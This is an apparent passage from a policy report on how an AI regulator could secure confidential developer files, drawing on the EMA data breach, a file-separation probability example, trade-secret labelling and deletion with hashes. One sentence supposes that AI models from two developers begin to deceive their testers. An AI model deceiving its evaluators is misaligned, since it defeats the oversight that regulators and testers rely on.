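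Storing files separately limits how much a thief can take at once. The EMA breach reached only one application, but that application held documents from several companies, so separating files by company would have limited the theft further. Suppose a regulator keeps one file from each of 30 AI developers in a single store, and thieves have a 1% chance of emptying it in any year. On average, the regulator would lose 0.3 files a year. With 30 separate stores, each with the same 1% risk, the average loss would be the same. The chance of at least one theft would rise to 1 − 0.99³⁰, or about 26%, but a thief would usually get one developer's file instead of all 30. As with leaks by customers, the risks would not really be independent, and stores with fewer files might attract fewer skilled attackers.

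Limiting each official to one company's file makes it harder for a regulator to compare companies. Fragile RNA was a problem for every maker of mRNA vaccines, and an official who could open only Pfizer's file would not have known whether Moderna had already solved it. An AI regulator would face the same difficulty if two developers' models began to deceive their testers in similar ways. It could let a few officials read every developer's files, but their accounts would then need the strongest protection.

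Companies could mark their trade secrets when they file. *Update on cyberattack* (Nolte, 2021) describes how, after the theft, EMA, the EU's computer emergency team, the Dutch police and a security company had to identify every document the intruders had opened, then check each one for trade secrets and personal data. EMA held its closing meeting with the affected companies on May 7, 2021, more than five months after the theft was discovered. Labels would have made this work faster, but companies have a strong incentive to mark too much, so someone at the regulator would have to challenge excessive labels.

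Finally, a regulator can delete files it no longer needs. This would be fairly easy for the AI Office, because developers that follow the code of practice have to keep their old documentation for ten years. The Office could delete its copy after a review and keep only a hash to check any copy the developer supplied later. But if the developer had lost or altered the original, the Office would know only that something was wrong and would no longer have the evidence.
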